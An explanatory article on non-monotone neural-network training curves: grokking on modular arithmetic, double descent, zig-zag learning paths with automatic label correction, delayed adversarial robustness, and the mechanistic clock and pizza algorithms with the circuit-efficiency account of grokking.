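# Non-monotone training curves in neural networks: grokking, zig-zag learning paths and automatic label correction

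## Training curves and the ways they depart from steady improvement

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights to bring the network's outputs closer to the answers in a set of examples. A training curve plots the network's loss (a measure of error) or its accuracy against the amount of training. Most people expect performance to improve quickly at first, then slowly, and then level off, but many real curves look different. Some networks give correct outputs for every training example long before they begin to do so for new ones. On a mislabelled example, a network's output may move towards the right answer and then away from it. Performance on new data can also worsen for a long stretch of training before it improves again. A curve is non-monotone if the plotted quantity changes direction at least once.

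### Data, loss and training steps

Most experiments on this subject use supervised classification. Each example pairs an input with a label, such as a photograph with the word "plane" or a sum with its answer, and the network predicts the label from the input. Researchers split the examples into as many as three parts. The network learns only from the training data. Researchers use validation data to make decisions about the run, such as which settings to use and when to stop. They leave test data unused until the end, because a score that has guided those decisions is no longer an independent check. Validation and test data are both called held-out data. Small studies often have only one held-out set, and the name for it varies. *Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022), the best-known paper on late generalisation, calls everything outside the training set validation data, while *Do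 Machine Learning Models Memorize or Generalize?* (Pearce, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2023) calls it test data.

For each input, the network outputs a probability for every possible class. Accuracy is the share of examples on which the most probable class matches the label. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is finer-grained because it depends on the probability that the network gives to the label. For one example, it is minus the natural logarithm of that probability, and the loss on a dataset is the average over its examples. A probability of 1 gives a loss of 0, a probability of 0.5 gives 0.69, and the loss grows without limit as the probability approaches zero.

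Training lowers the loss by gradient descent. The gradient measures, for each weight, how much the loss would change if that weight increased a little. The algorithm then moves every weight a short distance in the direction that reduces the loss:

new weights = old weights − learning rate × gradient

The learning rate is a small number that sets how far each update moves the network's parameters. Computing the gradient over a large dataset is slow, so most training runs use stochastic gradient descent, which estimates the gradient from a small random batch of examples. Each update is called a step, and one pass through the whole training set is an epoch. With 50,000 training images and batches of 500, an epoch takes 100 steps. An update that improves the fit to one batch may worsen the fit to the others. Ren (2025) points out in the doctoral thesis *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* that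 a single step is not guaranteed to lower the total loss. Some jitter is therefore normal in any training curve, and only larger or longer-lasting departures need explaining.

### How loss can change while accuracy does not

Suppose a network gives the correct class a probability of 0.10 and a rival class 0.50. Its answer is wrong, and its loss on the example is 2.30. After some training, the correct class reaches 0.45 while the rival stays at 0.50. The loss has fallen to 0.80, about a third of what it was, but the answer is still wrong, so accuracy has not changed. If the correct class then rises to 0.48 and the rival drops to 0.47, the loss falls by less than 0.07, but the answer becomes correct. If this happens for many examples at about the same time, accuracy jumps even though the underlying probabilities have changed gradually.

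Loss on held-out data can also rise while accuracy stays the same. Suppose a network classifies nine of ten held-out examples correctly, giving the correct class a probability of 0.99 each time, and misclassifies the tenth, giving the correct class a probability of 0.10. The average loss is 0.24. If the probability of the correct class on the tenth example falls to 0.001, the average loss rises to 0.70 and accuracy stays at 90 per cent. A rising held-out loss can therefore mean that the network makes more mistakes, or only that it makes the same ones with greater confidence.

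### Overfitting and the case for stopping early

A network overfits when it does well on its training data but badly on held-out data. In the extreme case it memorises, fitting the training examples one by one in a way that does not help on unseen examples. Label noise, meaning wrong labels in the training set, makes overfitting worse because a network that fits a wrong label has learned something false. Wrong labels occur by accident in large datasets. Experimenters also add them deliberately, so that they know which labels are wrong and can observe how the network handles them.

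Weight decay is a common remedy for overfitting. It shrinks all weights slightly at every step, regardless of the examples, so a weight stays large only if the loss keeps pushing it up. Fitting the data can therefore conflict with keeping the weights small. Pearce and colleagues trained a tiny network to judge whether the first three digits in a string of thirty ones and zeros contained an odd number of ones. Shortly before the network generalised, its training loss rose slightly as weight decay shrank the weights and made the fit a little worse. A small rise in training loss does not necessarily mean that something has gone wrong.

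The other standard remedy is early stopping, which means ending the run, or saving the weights, at the point where held-out performance is best so far. This practice assumes that held-out loss falls while the network learns what the examples have in common, rises when it starts to memorise them, and does not improve after that. According to Quanta Magazine's *How Do Machines ‘Grok’ Data?* (2024), this was the prevailing view when a team at OpenAI began to train small networks on arithmetic, and the run that contradicted it continued only because a team member went on holiday and forgot to switch it off. The assumption is still a sensible default for large networks trained on ordinary data. The position paper *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (Jeffares and van der Schaar, 2025) describes test curves that closely follow training curves as typical at scale.

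### Four departures from steady improvement

In grokking, or delayed generalisation, a network fits its training data early but shows little or no skill on held-out data until much later. Held-out accuracy can stay near the level of guessing, on what researchers call a plateau, and then jump. Held-out loss is often the non-monotone quantity. When Power and colleagues trained a network on division modulo 97 (arithmetic in which the numbers wrap round after 96, as hours do on a clock), held-out loss rose from about the 100th step to about the 100,000th before it fell. A rule that stopped training at the first lasting rise in this loss would have ended the run long before the network generalised. Accuracy can stay near one per cent, the level of guessing among 97 possible answers, while loss rises, because loss also depends on the network's confidence. A network that spreads its probability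 evenly over the answers has a loss of 4.57, and one that is confidently wrong has a higher loss at the same accuracy.

Grokking has no strict definition. Jeffares and van der Schaar observe that researchers tend to call a curve more "grokking-like" when the delay is longer, the training accuracy is closer to perfect and the jump in test performance is more abrupt. They add that the jump often looks striking because the plot shows accuracy, and that plots of the loss are less remarkable. A steep accuracy curve is therefore poor evidence of a sudden change inside the network. The delay still needs explaining, however, because the held-out loss also improves late.

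The verb "to grok" comes from *Stranger in a Strange Land*, a novel that Robert Heinlein published in 1961. As Endemann explains in *Grokking* (2024), Heinlein used it for an understanding so complete that people absorb what they have understood into themselves. Power, Burda and colleagues (2021) applied the term to neural networks in a workshop version of their paper *Grokking*, a year before the paper that made it popular. They observed only that held-out performance improved late, although the name suggests insight.

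In epoch-wise double descent, test error (the share of wrong answers on test data) falls, rises and falls again within one training run. Preetum Nakkiran and colleagues first reported the pattern for deep networks in 2019, according to *Deep Double Descent via Smooth Interpolation* (2022). In model-wise double descent, by contrast, test error is plotted against network size, and each point comes from a separate run. The epoch-wise pattern is easier to study with label noise, which amplifies the effect according to *Deep double descent*, OpenAI's post on the 2019 work.

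Power and colleagues describe the late fall in their own validation loss as a double descent, so the boundary between grokking and epoch-wise double descent is not sharp. The most useful way to tell them apart is by accuracy on held-out data before the hump in the curve. A network in epoch-wise double descent has already learned something that carries over to new data when its test error starts to rise, while in a clear case of grokking the network is still close to guessing at that stage.

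Training loss can spike or oscillate. A spike is a jump in loss over a few steps, much larger than the normal variation between batches, and the loss usually recovers afterwards. An oscillation is a swing that repeats. Held-out accuracy can swing as well. Pearce and colleagues found settings under which a network starts to generalise, switches to memorising its training data, and then generalises again. Such cases make it harder to choose when to stop training, because a network that has begun to generalise may not continue to do so.

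Unlike the other departures from steady improvement, zig-zag paths occur in the learning of single examples. A learning path is the sequence of class probabilities that a network gives to one example over the course of training. Ren, Guo and Sutherland (2022) tracked these paths in *Better Supervisory Signals by Observing Learning Paths* and named the zig-zag pattern. It occurs when a label is wrong, as when a picture of a horse is labelled "plane", or merely improbable, as when an ambiguous picture has a label that most people would not have chosen. The path first moves towards the true class probabilities, because the network is also learning from similar examples with better labels, and later turns towards the example's own label. For the mislabelled horse, the probability of "horse" rises and then falls. In between, the network may predict "horse" even though the training label is still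 "plane". This is automatic label correction, and it is lost when the path turns towards "plane". Ren and colleagues acknowledge that Sheng Liu and co-authors had already studied almost the same problem in 2020.

### Dataset averages and single examples

A training curve for a whole dataset is an average, so it can stay flat while the network's predictions on individual examples change a lot. In a task with two classes, for example, the probability of the correct class might rise from 0.3 to 0.8 on one example and fall from 0.8 to 0.3 on another over a stretch of training. Average loss and accuracy on the two examples would be the same at the end as at the beginning, even though the network now classifies the first correctly and the second incorrectly.

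Ren and colleagues ran an experiment that shows how an average can hide a reversal. They gave wrong labels to 1,000 of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. At the start, the network predicted the true class of about 10 per cent of these images, the rate expected by chance. This figure rose to around 70 per cent at the point where early stopping would have ended the run, then fell to zero by the end because the network had memorised the wrong labels. The usual training-accuracy curve shows almost nothing of this, because the mislabelled images make up 2 per cent of the set and can shift the curve by two percentage points at most. The curve also scores each prediction against the label in the dataset, so a switch from the true class to the wrong label counts as an improvement.

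Early stopping has opposite effects in the two best-studied cases. It preserves the label corrections that a network makes on mislabelled photographs, which further training would destroy, but in the arithmetic runs it ends training before the network has learned the general solution. A practitioner cannot tell which case applies from the first rise in held-out loss alone.

Single learning paths are noisy. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, the raw path of a difficult image wandered over almost the whole range of possible predictions, and Ren and colleagues could see the zig-zag only after smoothing the path with a moving average. Comparing the network's predictions for such an image at two arbitrary moments could suggest progress, decline or no change.

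## Grokking: the original experiments and where it has been found since

### Filling in tables of operations

Power and colleagues trained a network on a random share of the entries in a table and kept the rest as validation data to test whether the network could fill them in. The table lists the result of a binary operation, a rule that combines two items into a third, for every possible pair. For addition modulo 97, it has 97 rows and 97 columns, or 9,409 entries. Most of the operations were sums, differences, quotients and polynomials modulo 97. A few came from the group S5, the 120 ways of rearranging five objects, where the product of two rearrangements is the result of doing one after the other.

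The network receives each number or rearrangement as an arbitrary symbol. Nothing in the input indicates that 36 comes after 35, so the network has to learn how the symbols relate from the equations they appear in. All the runs used a small transformer, the type of network behind current language models, with two layers and about 400,000 weights, not counting those that encode the symbols.

For the best-known curve, the team trained a network on half of the table for division modulo 97. The network fitted nearly all of its training equations in fewer than 1,000 steps, but validation accuracy barely moved until about step 100,000 and came close to perfect only near step 1,000,000. With batches of 512 equations, the usual size in these experiments, a million steps is roughly 100,000 passes through the training set. Most of the team's other runs had weight decay and a limit of 100,000 steps.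 For this run, the team switched weight decay off and allowed ten times as many steps, to emphasise how late generalisation can begin.

The delay also depends on the share of the table used for training. For all the operations, it was typical when this share was close to the minimum the network needed to generalise within the step limit. With larger shares, the validation curve followed the training curve more closely.

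Power and colleagues measured this dependence by timing networks on S5 until validation accuracy first reached 99 per cent. When the training share was around 25 to 30 per cent, removing 1 per cent of the data lengthened the median time by 40 to 50 per cent. If that 1 per cent is of the whole table, the median time grows five- to eightfold as the share falls from 30 to 25 per cent. The networks still fit the training data in 1,000 to 10,000 steps, and tended to do so faster as the dataset shrank.

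*Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (Kataria, 2026), an unreviewed preprint, reports that the time to generalisation depends less steeply on the amount of data. Kataria trained simpler networks on modular arithmetic in 384 configurations and fitted a formula for the time at which generalisation begins. This time is roughly inversely proportional to the square of the amount of data, so doubling the data makes generalisation about four times as fast. Doubling the width of the network makes it only 1.2 times as fast. The formula accounts for about 73 per cent of the variation between runs. It implies that cutting the data from 30 to 25 per cent of a table would lengthen the wait by about 45 per cent in total. The two results need not conflict, because Power and colleagues measured the effect near the smallest workable share of data, where the wait grows fastest, and a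 single formula fitted to many configurations can understate that growth.

Power and colleagues also compared training methods on S5, with a limit of 100,000 steps. They started from Adam, a popular variant of gradient descent that adapts the update size for each weight. Weight decay helped most, more than halving the amount of data the network needed compared with most of the other methods. Pulling the weights towards their initial values instead of towards zero also worked, though less well. Random noise helped too, whether from small batches or from random numbers added to the weights. Some networks with neither noise nor weight decay still generalised when they had a large share of the table. The learning rate had to be within about a tenfold range. With every method the network fitted its training data within 10,000 steps, so the differences between methods emerged only afterwards.

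Operations in which the order of the inputs does not matter, such as x + y, tended to need less data than similar ones in which it does, such as x − y. For x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, the network did not generalise within the step limit even when trained on 95 per cent of the table, so a plateau may last longer than any practical training run.

In a further experiment, the team replaced the answers to as many as 3,000 training equations with answers from other equations. The networks eventually reached 100 per cent training accuracy every time, including on the wrong answers. Up to about 1,000 wrong answers did little harm to accuracy on held-out equations, so a network can evidently memorise many exceptions and still learn the rule.

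### Images, film reviews and molecules

Networks that train on ordinary data do not usually show such a delay. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) tried to produce one on three tasks by shrinking the training set and multiplying the random initial weights by a constant. They scaled the weights because of their theory that solutions that generalise have a moderate weight norm (the overall size of the weights), so a network that starts well above that norm takes a long time to reach it.

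| Task | Network | Training examples | Initial weights | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising handwritten digits (MNIST) | Three-layer fully connected network | 1,000 of the usual 60,000 | Enlarged, ninefold in one set of runs | Quick fit, with a much later rise in test accuracy |
| Judging whether a film review is positive (IMDb) | LSTM, which reads a text one word at a time | 1,000 from a collection of 50,000 | Six times the standard size | Fit within 100 steps, generalisation from about step 1,000 |
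| Predicting how easily an electric field distorts a molecule's electron cloud (QM9) | Graph network, which works on a molecule's atoms and bonds | 200 | Three times the standard size | Sharp drop in test loss around step 10,000 |

With standard initial weights, the delay did not appear on any of the three datasets. On film reviews, the run with enlarged weights also used weight decay and the standard run did not, so the enlarged weights may not be the only cause of the delay. On the molecules, neither run used weight decay, so that comparison is better evidence that the enlarged weights caused it. The jump on film reviews was less sharp than on arithmetic. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that signs of grokking are usually weaker outside arithmetic, and they call enlarging the weights "a bit artificial".

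Liu and colleagues attribute the difference between arithmetic and MNIST to the network's internal representation, meaning the way it encodes its inputs. For MNIST, the raw pixels are already a good encoding, so a network that has fitted its training data without finding a better one still reaches about 95 per cent test accuracy, and a better encoding raises this to 100. For modular addition, a network that has fitted its training data with a poor encoding scores no better than chance on the test set, while a good encoding takes it to 100 per cent. They also ran the experiment in reverse. They started a transformer on modular addition with smaller weights, held the weight norm constant during training, and nearly eliminated the delay.

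Delayed generalisation does not require a neural network. In *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023) found it in linear regression and in Gaussian processes, a statistical method that predicts an unknown value from known values at similar points. They also induced it on arithmetic tasks by adding input dimensions that carried spurious information. According to *Scaling and Renormalization in Neural Networks* (2026), other researchers have found it in other group operations, in the learning of local rules and in non-neural models that learn features.

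In the preprint *To Grok Grokking*, Xu, Vardi and Safran (2026) proved that grokking occurs in ridge regression, which fits a linear formula while penalising large coefficients. When the formula has more coefficients than there are examples, gradient descent with weight decay can fit the data early, predict poorly for a long time, and eventually bring its error on new data as close to zero as one likes. Changing the training settings can lengthen or remove the delay. They conclude that grokking results from specific training conditions and is not an inherent failure of deep learning.

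### Robustness that arrives late

Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk (2024), in *Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why*, kept the initial weights at their standard size but measured test accuracy on adversarial examples, which are inputs with small alterations designed to make the network fail. They made each one by repeatedly nudging a test image's pixels in the direction that raised the network's loss, while keeping the change to each pixel below a fixed limit. They generated new examples throughout training so that the attack always targeted the current network.

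On CIFAR-10, a ResNet18 (a common 18-layer image network) learned to classify ordinary test images long before it could resist the attack. Its accuracy on images altered by the attack began to rise after about 10,000 steps and almost matched its accuracy on ordinary images after 200,000. Humayun and colleagues call this delayed robustness. They also observed it in smaller networks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, in a ResNet18 on a set of larger photographs called Imagenette, and in a small language model.

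The late gain in robustness did not require enlarged weights, and most of the runs had no weight decay. But it did depend on leaving out batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network according to their average and spread in the current batch. When Humayun and colleagues added batch normalisation to their CIFAR-10 networks, the gain disappeared or came much later. ResNet18, one of their main examples, normally includes batch normalisation, so the word "always" in their title is too strong.

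Several other changes shifted the timing. The gain came earlier with more training data, as it does in arithmetic when a network trains on a larger share of the table. It also came earlier in wider and deeper networks. Random labels, which a network can only memorise, delayed the internal change that precedes the gain. Weight decay sped up or slowed down that change, depending on the amount.

Humayun and colleagues propose a geometric explanation. A network built from ReLU units, which output zero for any negative signal and pass positive signals on unchanged, divides the space of possible inputs into regions and applies one linear formula within each. A small change is enough to move an image near many boundaries into a region with a different formula. The researchers estimated how many boundaries lie close to each data point. In most of their runs, this number fell at first, rose as the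 network fitted its training data, and then fell again as the boundaries moved away from the data and gathered where one class meets another. Robustness improved during the second fall. The researchers have no theory of why the boundaries move so late.

Testing with a single attack can overestimate robustness. The attack in these experiments follows the gradient, and *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) describes cases in which gradients became so small that the computer rounded them to zero. The attack then fails even if a damaging alteration exists. Long training can cause this by making the network very confident, which shrinks the gradient.

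In a 2026 preprint, *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness*, Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues used AutoAttack, which combines several attacks, and again found late gains in robustness in networks of several types, including a ResNet18 and image transformers. They attribute the movement of the boundaries to massive activations, a handful of internal signals that grow far larger than the rest. When they set the four largest to zero in a small image transformer, the share of predictions that stayed the same under attack fell from 40 to 22 per cent, compared with 39 per cent when they zeroed four signals at random. Zeroing the four largest also reduced accuracy on unaltered images from 72 to 59 per cent, so some of the lost robustness may reflect general damage to the network.

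### The dispute over relevance

Jeffares and van der Schaar class grokking as an edge case, a phenomenon that challenges intuition but does not feature prominently in practical applications. They point out that most demonstrations use small algorithmic datasets, that the effect generally weakens as the dataset grows, and that attempts to observe its standard form in realistic settings have so far failed. On other kinds of data, they say, experimenters produce grokking by greatly enlarging the initial weights, and the known studies that leave out this step report ordinary generalisation. The original experiments fit this account, since the delay was longest when the network had barely enough data.

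Humayun and colleagues take their results as a sign that grokking is common in deep learning and not restricted to particular tasks or initial weights. But their evidence does not contradict the observation about standard grokking, because their image networks with standard initial weights showed the long delay on adversarial examples, not on the ordinary test set. Jeffares and van der Schaar also mention that robustness can keep improving after validation performance has levelled off. They credit this finding to a 2025 paper by Prieto and colleagues and treat it as an extension of the original idea. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether a late gain on a harder test should also be called grokking.

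The length of the delay depends on how success is defined. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026), a preprint about a simplified model, distinguishes between fitting the training data, learning a useful feature and reaching high test accuracy. A model may have almost learned the right feature but remain below the required accuracy because some of its earlier fit to irrelevant details is left over. Raising the requirement from 90 to 99 per cent can then lengthen the delay or make it endless, even though the training run is the same. When a network predicts quantities instead of classes, the experimenter must also choose how small an error counts as correct. In one toy experiment of this kind, Liu and colleagues counted errors below 0.01 as correct and obtained a grokking curve.

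Researchers have not agreed on a minimum delay either. The division network took about 1,000 times as many steps to generalise as to fit its training data, while the network trained on film reviews began to generalise after only about ten times as many. Miller and colleagues reserve the term "grokking" for models that reach perfect or nearly perfect accuracy on held-out data. Humayun and colleagues require only that generalisation come long after training error has approached zero, so a network that slowly becomes moderately robust can qualify under their definition but not under Miller's.

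How common grokking appears to be depends most on the choice of test set. Humayun and colleagues began by asking whether a network that shows no delay on its usual test set might show one on other examples. If any examples are allowed, the answer will often be yes, because a network rarely acquires all its skills at the same time, and the claim that networks always grok becomes very hard to refute. Adversarial examples are a less arbitrary choice, since anyone who relies on an image classifier has reason to care whether small alterations can fool it. Under either definition of grokking, stopping training when ordinary test accuracy levels off may miss a later gain in robustness in networks without batch normalisation.

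Jeffares and van der Schaar think grokking is still worth studying, but they object to explanations that apply only to grokking. As a parody of such explanations, they plot how many of a network's weights are prime numbers after rounding. The count follows test accuracy through a grokking run but does not help in training a better network. They credit research on grokking with encouraging better progress measures, which are quantities that change gradually while accuracy stays flat, and with prompting new accounts of how networks learn features. This research also led Prieto and colleagues to identify numerical instabilities in softmax, the function that turns a network's scores into probabilities, and to develop a more stable alternative.

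Small tasks also let a researcher check the network on every possible input, which realistic tasks do not. *Small Enough to Know Everything* (2026), another preprint, defends small tasks for this reason and tests whether three regularities from a very small transformer hold in larger ones. Two of them did. The third, which concerns the effect of weight decay, changed with model size, and part of it failed to reappear even at the original size. The experiments varied the model and kept the tasks small, so they are evidence about larger networks but not about photographs or ordinary text.

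## How a general algorithm replaces memorised answers inside the network

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, analysed a small transformer that had grokked addition modulo 113, a table of 12,769 entries. They worked out how the trained network adds two numbers, then looked for the same method at earlier points in training to find out when it had appeared.

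The network had one layer, with an attention stage, which combines information from different positions in the input, and a stage of 512 hidden units, or neurons. The researchers trained it with weight decay on 30 per cent of the table, about 3,830 pairs. Each step used the whole training set, so one step was one epoch. Training accuracy quickly reached 100 per cent, but test accuracy took around 10,000 steps to come close to that.

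### Addition as rotation

The finished network treats numbers as angles. It places each number a on a circle at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/p. Here p is the modulus, and k, the frequency, is the number of times the points go round the circle as a runs from 0 to p − 1. The network represents each point by its cosine and sine. Attention and the hidden units then combine the two inputs according to the standard identities for adding angles:

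cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

The last stage gives every possible answer c a score:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

For any given c, cos(wc) and sin(wc) are constants, so fixed output weights are enough for this stage. The score peaks at 1 when c equals a + b modulo p. The network takes a weighted sum of these scores over several frequencies, and softmax turns the totals into probabilities.

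If p = 7, a = 5 and b = 4, the sum is 9, so the correct answer is 2. At frequency k = 1, c = 2 scores cos(2π × 7/7) = 1 and c = 3 scores cos(2π × 6/7), about 0.62. The table gives the scores for all seven answers, with all frequencies weighted equally.

| Answer c | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | Total for k = 1 and 2 | Total for all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (correct) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 3.00 |
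| 1 or 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.40 | −0.50 |
| 0 or 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −1.12 | −0.50 |
| 5 or 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.28 | −0.50 |

With k = 1 alone, the correct answer leads by only 0.38. Doubling the k = 1 score would widen the lead to 0.75, but adding k = 2 widens it to 1.60, because the wrong answers that come closest at k = 1 score badly at k = 2. With all three frequencies, the lead is 3.50.

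Using several frequencies matters even more when the modulus is 113, because at any single frequency the best wrong answers score 0.998. At k = 14, these are the answers 8 places from the correct one, but they score −0.99 at k = 35. Answers 16 places away score well at both frequencies, and a third frequency lowers their total.

Several checks support this description. Of the 56 distinct frequencies, the network's encoding of its inputs had sizeable components at only six, and the later stages used five of them: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. A weighted sum of the five cosine terms accounted for 95 per cent of the variation in the scores. Because this match could be a by-product of some other method, Nanda and colleagues also removed parts of the output. Removing any one of the five key frequencies raised the loss sharply, while removing everything else lowered an already tiny loss by 70 per cent,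 so the rest of the output was slightly harmful. In four more runs from different random initial weights, the network learned the same algorithm with three or four key frequencies, which differed from run to run.

### Restricted loss, excluded loss and the three phases

Two measures from the removal experiments can be computed at any point in training. Restricted loss is the network's loss when only the key frequencies (and a constant) remain in its scores, and it measures how well the general algorithm would do on its own. Excluded loss is the loss on the training data with only the key frequencies removed, and it measures how well the network fits its training pairs without the general algorithm. The general algorithm cannot work without the five key frequencies, but removing them should do little damage to memorised answers, which should be spread over all the frequencies.

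During the memorisation phase (the first 1,400 steps), training loss and excluded loss fell while test loss and restricted loss stayed high. The network was fitting its training pairs without using the key frequencies.

Circuit formation lasted from step 1,400 to step 9,400. A circuit is a part of the network that performs an identifiable computation. Training loss and test loss were both flat in this phase, but excluded loss rose, which means that the fit to the training data came to depend on the key frequencies. Restricted loss began to fall, and the sum of the squared weights also fell, which suggests that weight decay was involved.

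Test accuracy jumped only in the cleanup phase, between steps 9,400 and 14,000. Test loss dropped suddenly, restricted loss kept falling, excluded loss levelled off and the weights shrank sharply. The general circuit already existed by then, but the remains of the memorised answers were still adding misleading scores on unseen pairs, which outweighed the correct ones. Test accuracy rose as these remains disappeared. Accuracy computed from the key frequencies alone improved before the network's actual accuracy did, which supports this reading. In the four additional runs, memorisation also ended at around step 1,400, but the later phases came at different times.

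Nanda and colleagues could compute both measures for earlier training steps only after they had found the key frequencies in the finished network. According to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), researchers typically derive progress measures this way. Nanda and colleagues suggest a variant that computes excluded loss for each of the 56 frequencies and takes the largest value. This variant does not require knowing the key frequencies in advance, but it does require knowing the algorithm. They also say they have no general way to predict when the jump will come.

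### Why the general circuit displaces the memorised answers

The three phases don't explain why a network that already fits its training data should change its method. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, explain the change by the size of the weights each circuit needs. Once a circuit gets every training example right, larger scores can still lower cross-entropy by making the network more confident. Larger scores require larger weights, but weight decay shrinks the weights. Training therefore tends to strengthen the circuit that produces larger scores for a given weight norm, which they call the more efficient circuit.

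On this account, grokking needs a general circuit that is more efficient than the memorising one but slower to learn. The network memorises first because that is quicker, and can then lower its total penalty by strengthening the general circuit and weakening the memorising one. Varma and colleagues tested this reasoning in a simulation with two ready-made lookup tables, one correct on all data and the other correct only on the training data. Gradient descent adjusted the strength of each. When the general table needed half as much weight norm as the memorising one and started more slowly, the simulation produced a grokking curve. When the general table needed twice as much, test loss stayed high. When the two tables were equally fast, test loss fell at the same time as training loss. The simulation shows that these conditions are sufficient for grokking, but not that they hold in a real network.

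Researchers can test this account by varying the size of the dataset. Suppose the training set grows by one pair. A circuit that adds correctly already produces the right answer, so it needs no change. A memorising circuit must store one more answer, which takes more weight norm if its scores are to stay as high as before. Memorising should therefore need less weight norm than adding for very small datasets and more for large ones. The size at which the two circuits are equally efficient is the critical dataset size.

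Varma and colleagues separately measured the weight norm that memorisation and generalisation each need to produce a given score. For pure memorisation, they trained networks on random labels, which leave no rule to learn. For pure generalisation, they used large training sets and kept only networks whose scores came almost entirely from the trigonometric algorithm. The required norm increased with the number of training examples for memorising networks but not for generalising ones. However, runs of the same kind differed a lot, and the most efficient memorising networks needed a smaller norm than some generalising ones.

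### Ungrokking and semi-grokking

If the account is right, a network that has grokked should return to memorising when its training continues on a dataset below the critical size. Varma and colleagues call this ungrokking. They trained one-layer transformers on the full table for addition modulo 113, then continued training them on subsets of 390 to 1,494 pairs. On the smallest subsets, accuracy on the omitted pairs fell from 100 per cent to nearly zero, while training accuracy stayed at 100 per cent. On subsets of about 800 to 1,000 pairs, some networks ended with around 70 per cent accuracy on the omitted pairs.

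Neural networks often lose old skills when they train on new material, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Here the network lost accuracy without any new material. It had already trained on the omitted pairs, and nothing in the smaller dataset contradicted them. The account also implies that the strength of weight decay should not affect the critical size, because stronger decay penalises both circuits more. In the experiment, accuracy fell at almost the same dataset size for every strength tested. Accuracy also fell in many cases on nine other tasks with modular arithmetic or rearrangements, and for most tasks the dataset size at which it fell again did not depend on weight decay.

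Semi-grokking is delayed generalisation that stops at a middling accuracy. It might occur near the critical dataset size, where neither circuit has a clear advantage. The account does not strictly imply this, because training could also settle on one of the two circuits. Varma and colleagues trained ten networks at each of 20 dataset sizes between 1,500 and 2,050 pairs. At least 6 of the 200 runs clearly ended in semi-grokking, and in one of them test accuracy settled at 83 per cent. Many other runs stayed at a middling accuracy for millions of steps and then improved. With 1,532 pairs, one network stayed at about 55 per cent for 10 million steps before it reached 100 per cent.

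Ungrokking confirms the account more strongly than semi-grokking does, because the account predicted both the sharp drop and its independence from weight decay. Semi-grokking was rare, and Varma and colleagues suspect that many of the affected networks would have generalised fully with more training, which would make semi-grokking a long but temporary plateau.

The two experiments also give different critical sizes. A network that started from random weights reached about 70 per cent accuracy with roughly 2,000 pairs, while networks that had already grokked kept this accuracy with fewer than half as many. A network evidently needs fewer examples to retain the general solution than to find it. Varma and colleagues conclude that the idea of a single critical size is too simple, because the initial weights and the course of training affect which circuits a network finds.

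The earlier experiments by Nanda and colleagues partly fit this account. With the modulus 113, their networks did not generalise within 40,000 steps when trained on 10 or 20 per cent of the table, grokked with 30 to 50 per cent, and generalised without a delay from 60 per cent upwards. With the modulus 53, where 30 per cent of the table is only about 840 pairs, networks never generalised at the usual weight decay but did when it was five times as strong. This seems to conflict with the claim that the strength of weight decay does not affect the outcome. The results would be compatible with that claim if the runs with weaker decay were too short, since weaker decay also slows generalisation.

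Varma and colleagues acknowledge that their account is incomplete because it depends on weight decay, and Power and colleagues saw grokking without any. They suggest that gradient descent may also favour efficient circuits to some degree, but they did not test this. They also did not isolate the memorising circuit. They do not know what algorithm it uses, so in networks that contain both circuits, they count any part of the scores that the trigonometric formula does not capture as memorisation. They warn that this method tends to overstate the general circuit and understate the memorising one.

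### Clocks and pizzas

Nanda and colleagues found variants of the same algorithm in every network that generalised with weight decay, including two-layer networks and those trained on other moduli. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) showed that a small change in a network's design can lead to a different algorithm. They trained transformers on addition modulo 59, some with ordinary attention and some with constant attention, which combines the two numbers the same way regardless of their values.

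The algorithm that Nanda and colleagues described is called the clock, because it adds angles as one adds hours on a clock face. It requires the network to multiply signals, and ordinary attention makes this possible. A network with constant attention can still average the two points on the circle, which gives the point halfway between them. For all pairs with the same sum, this midpoint lies on one line through the centre, so the direction of the line identifies the answer. This is the pizza algorithm, named after the slices into which these lines divide the disc. It needs absolute values instead of products, and ReLU units can easily compute them. The score for each frequency is now

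|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The new factor, the distance of the midpoint from the centre, makes some sums harder than others. With p = 7 and k = 1, the factor is 0.90 for 5 + 4, so the score changes little. For 5 + 2, the two points lie almost opposite each other and the factor is only 0.22. The correct answer, 0, then scores 0.08 higher than the next-best answers, compared with 0.38 without the factor.

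This weakness showed in the trained network with constant attention. When Zhong and colleagues reduced its encoding of the numbers to a single circle, it got 33 per cent of the sums right. With three circles, each for a different frequency, it got 91 per cent right, and the network with ordinary attention got 100 per cent. For each single circle, the pizza formula accounted for 99 per cent of the variation in the constant-attention network's scores, compared with 75 per cent for the clock formula.

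Zhong and colleagues also trained networks with intermediate degrees of attention. Networks with stronger attention learned the clock algorithm and those with weaker attention learned the pizza algorithm, though wider networks needed stronger attention to learn the clock. Many networks used neither algorithm. Only 34 per cent of one-layer networks with perfect validation accuracy arranged the numbers in near-perfect circles, and the share was between 6 and 12 per cent among networks with two to four layers. Some of the others arranged the numbers along a line or a three-dimensional curve, and Zhong and colleagues left the algorithms behind these patterns for later work.

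Perfect accuracy on held-out data therefore does not show which general algorithm a network has learned. The efficiency account is compatible with different algorithms, since it requires only that some general circuit be more efficient than memorising. But measurements based on the clock formula would count part of the general algorithm's output in a pizza network as memorisation.

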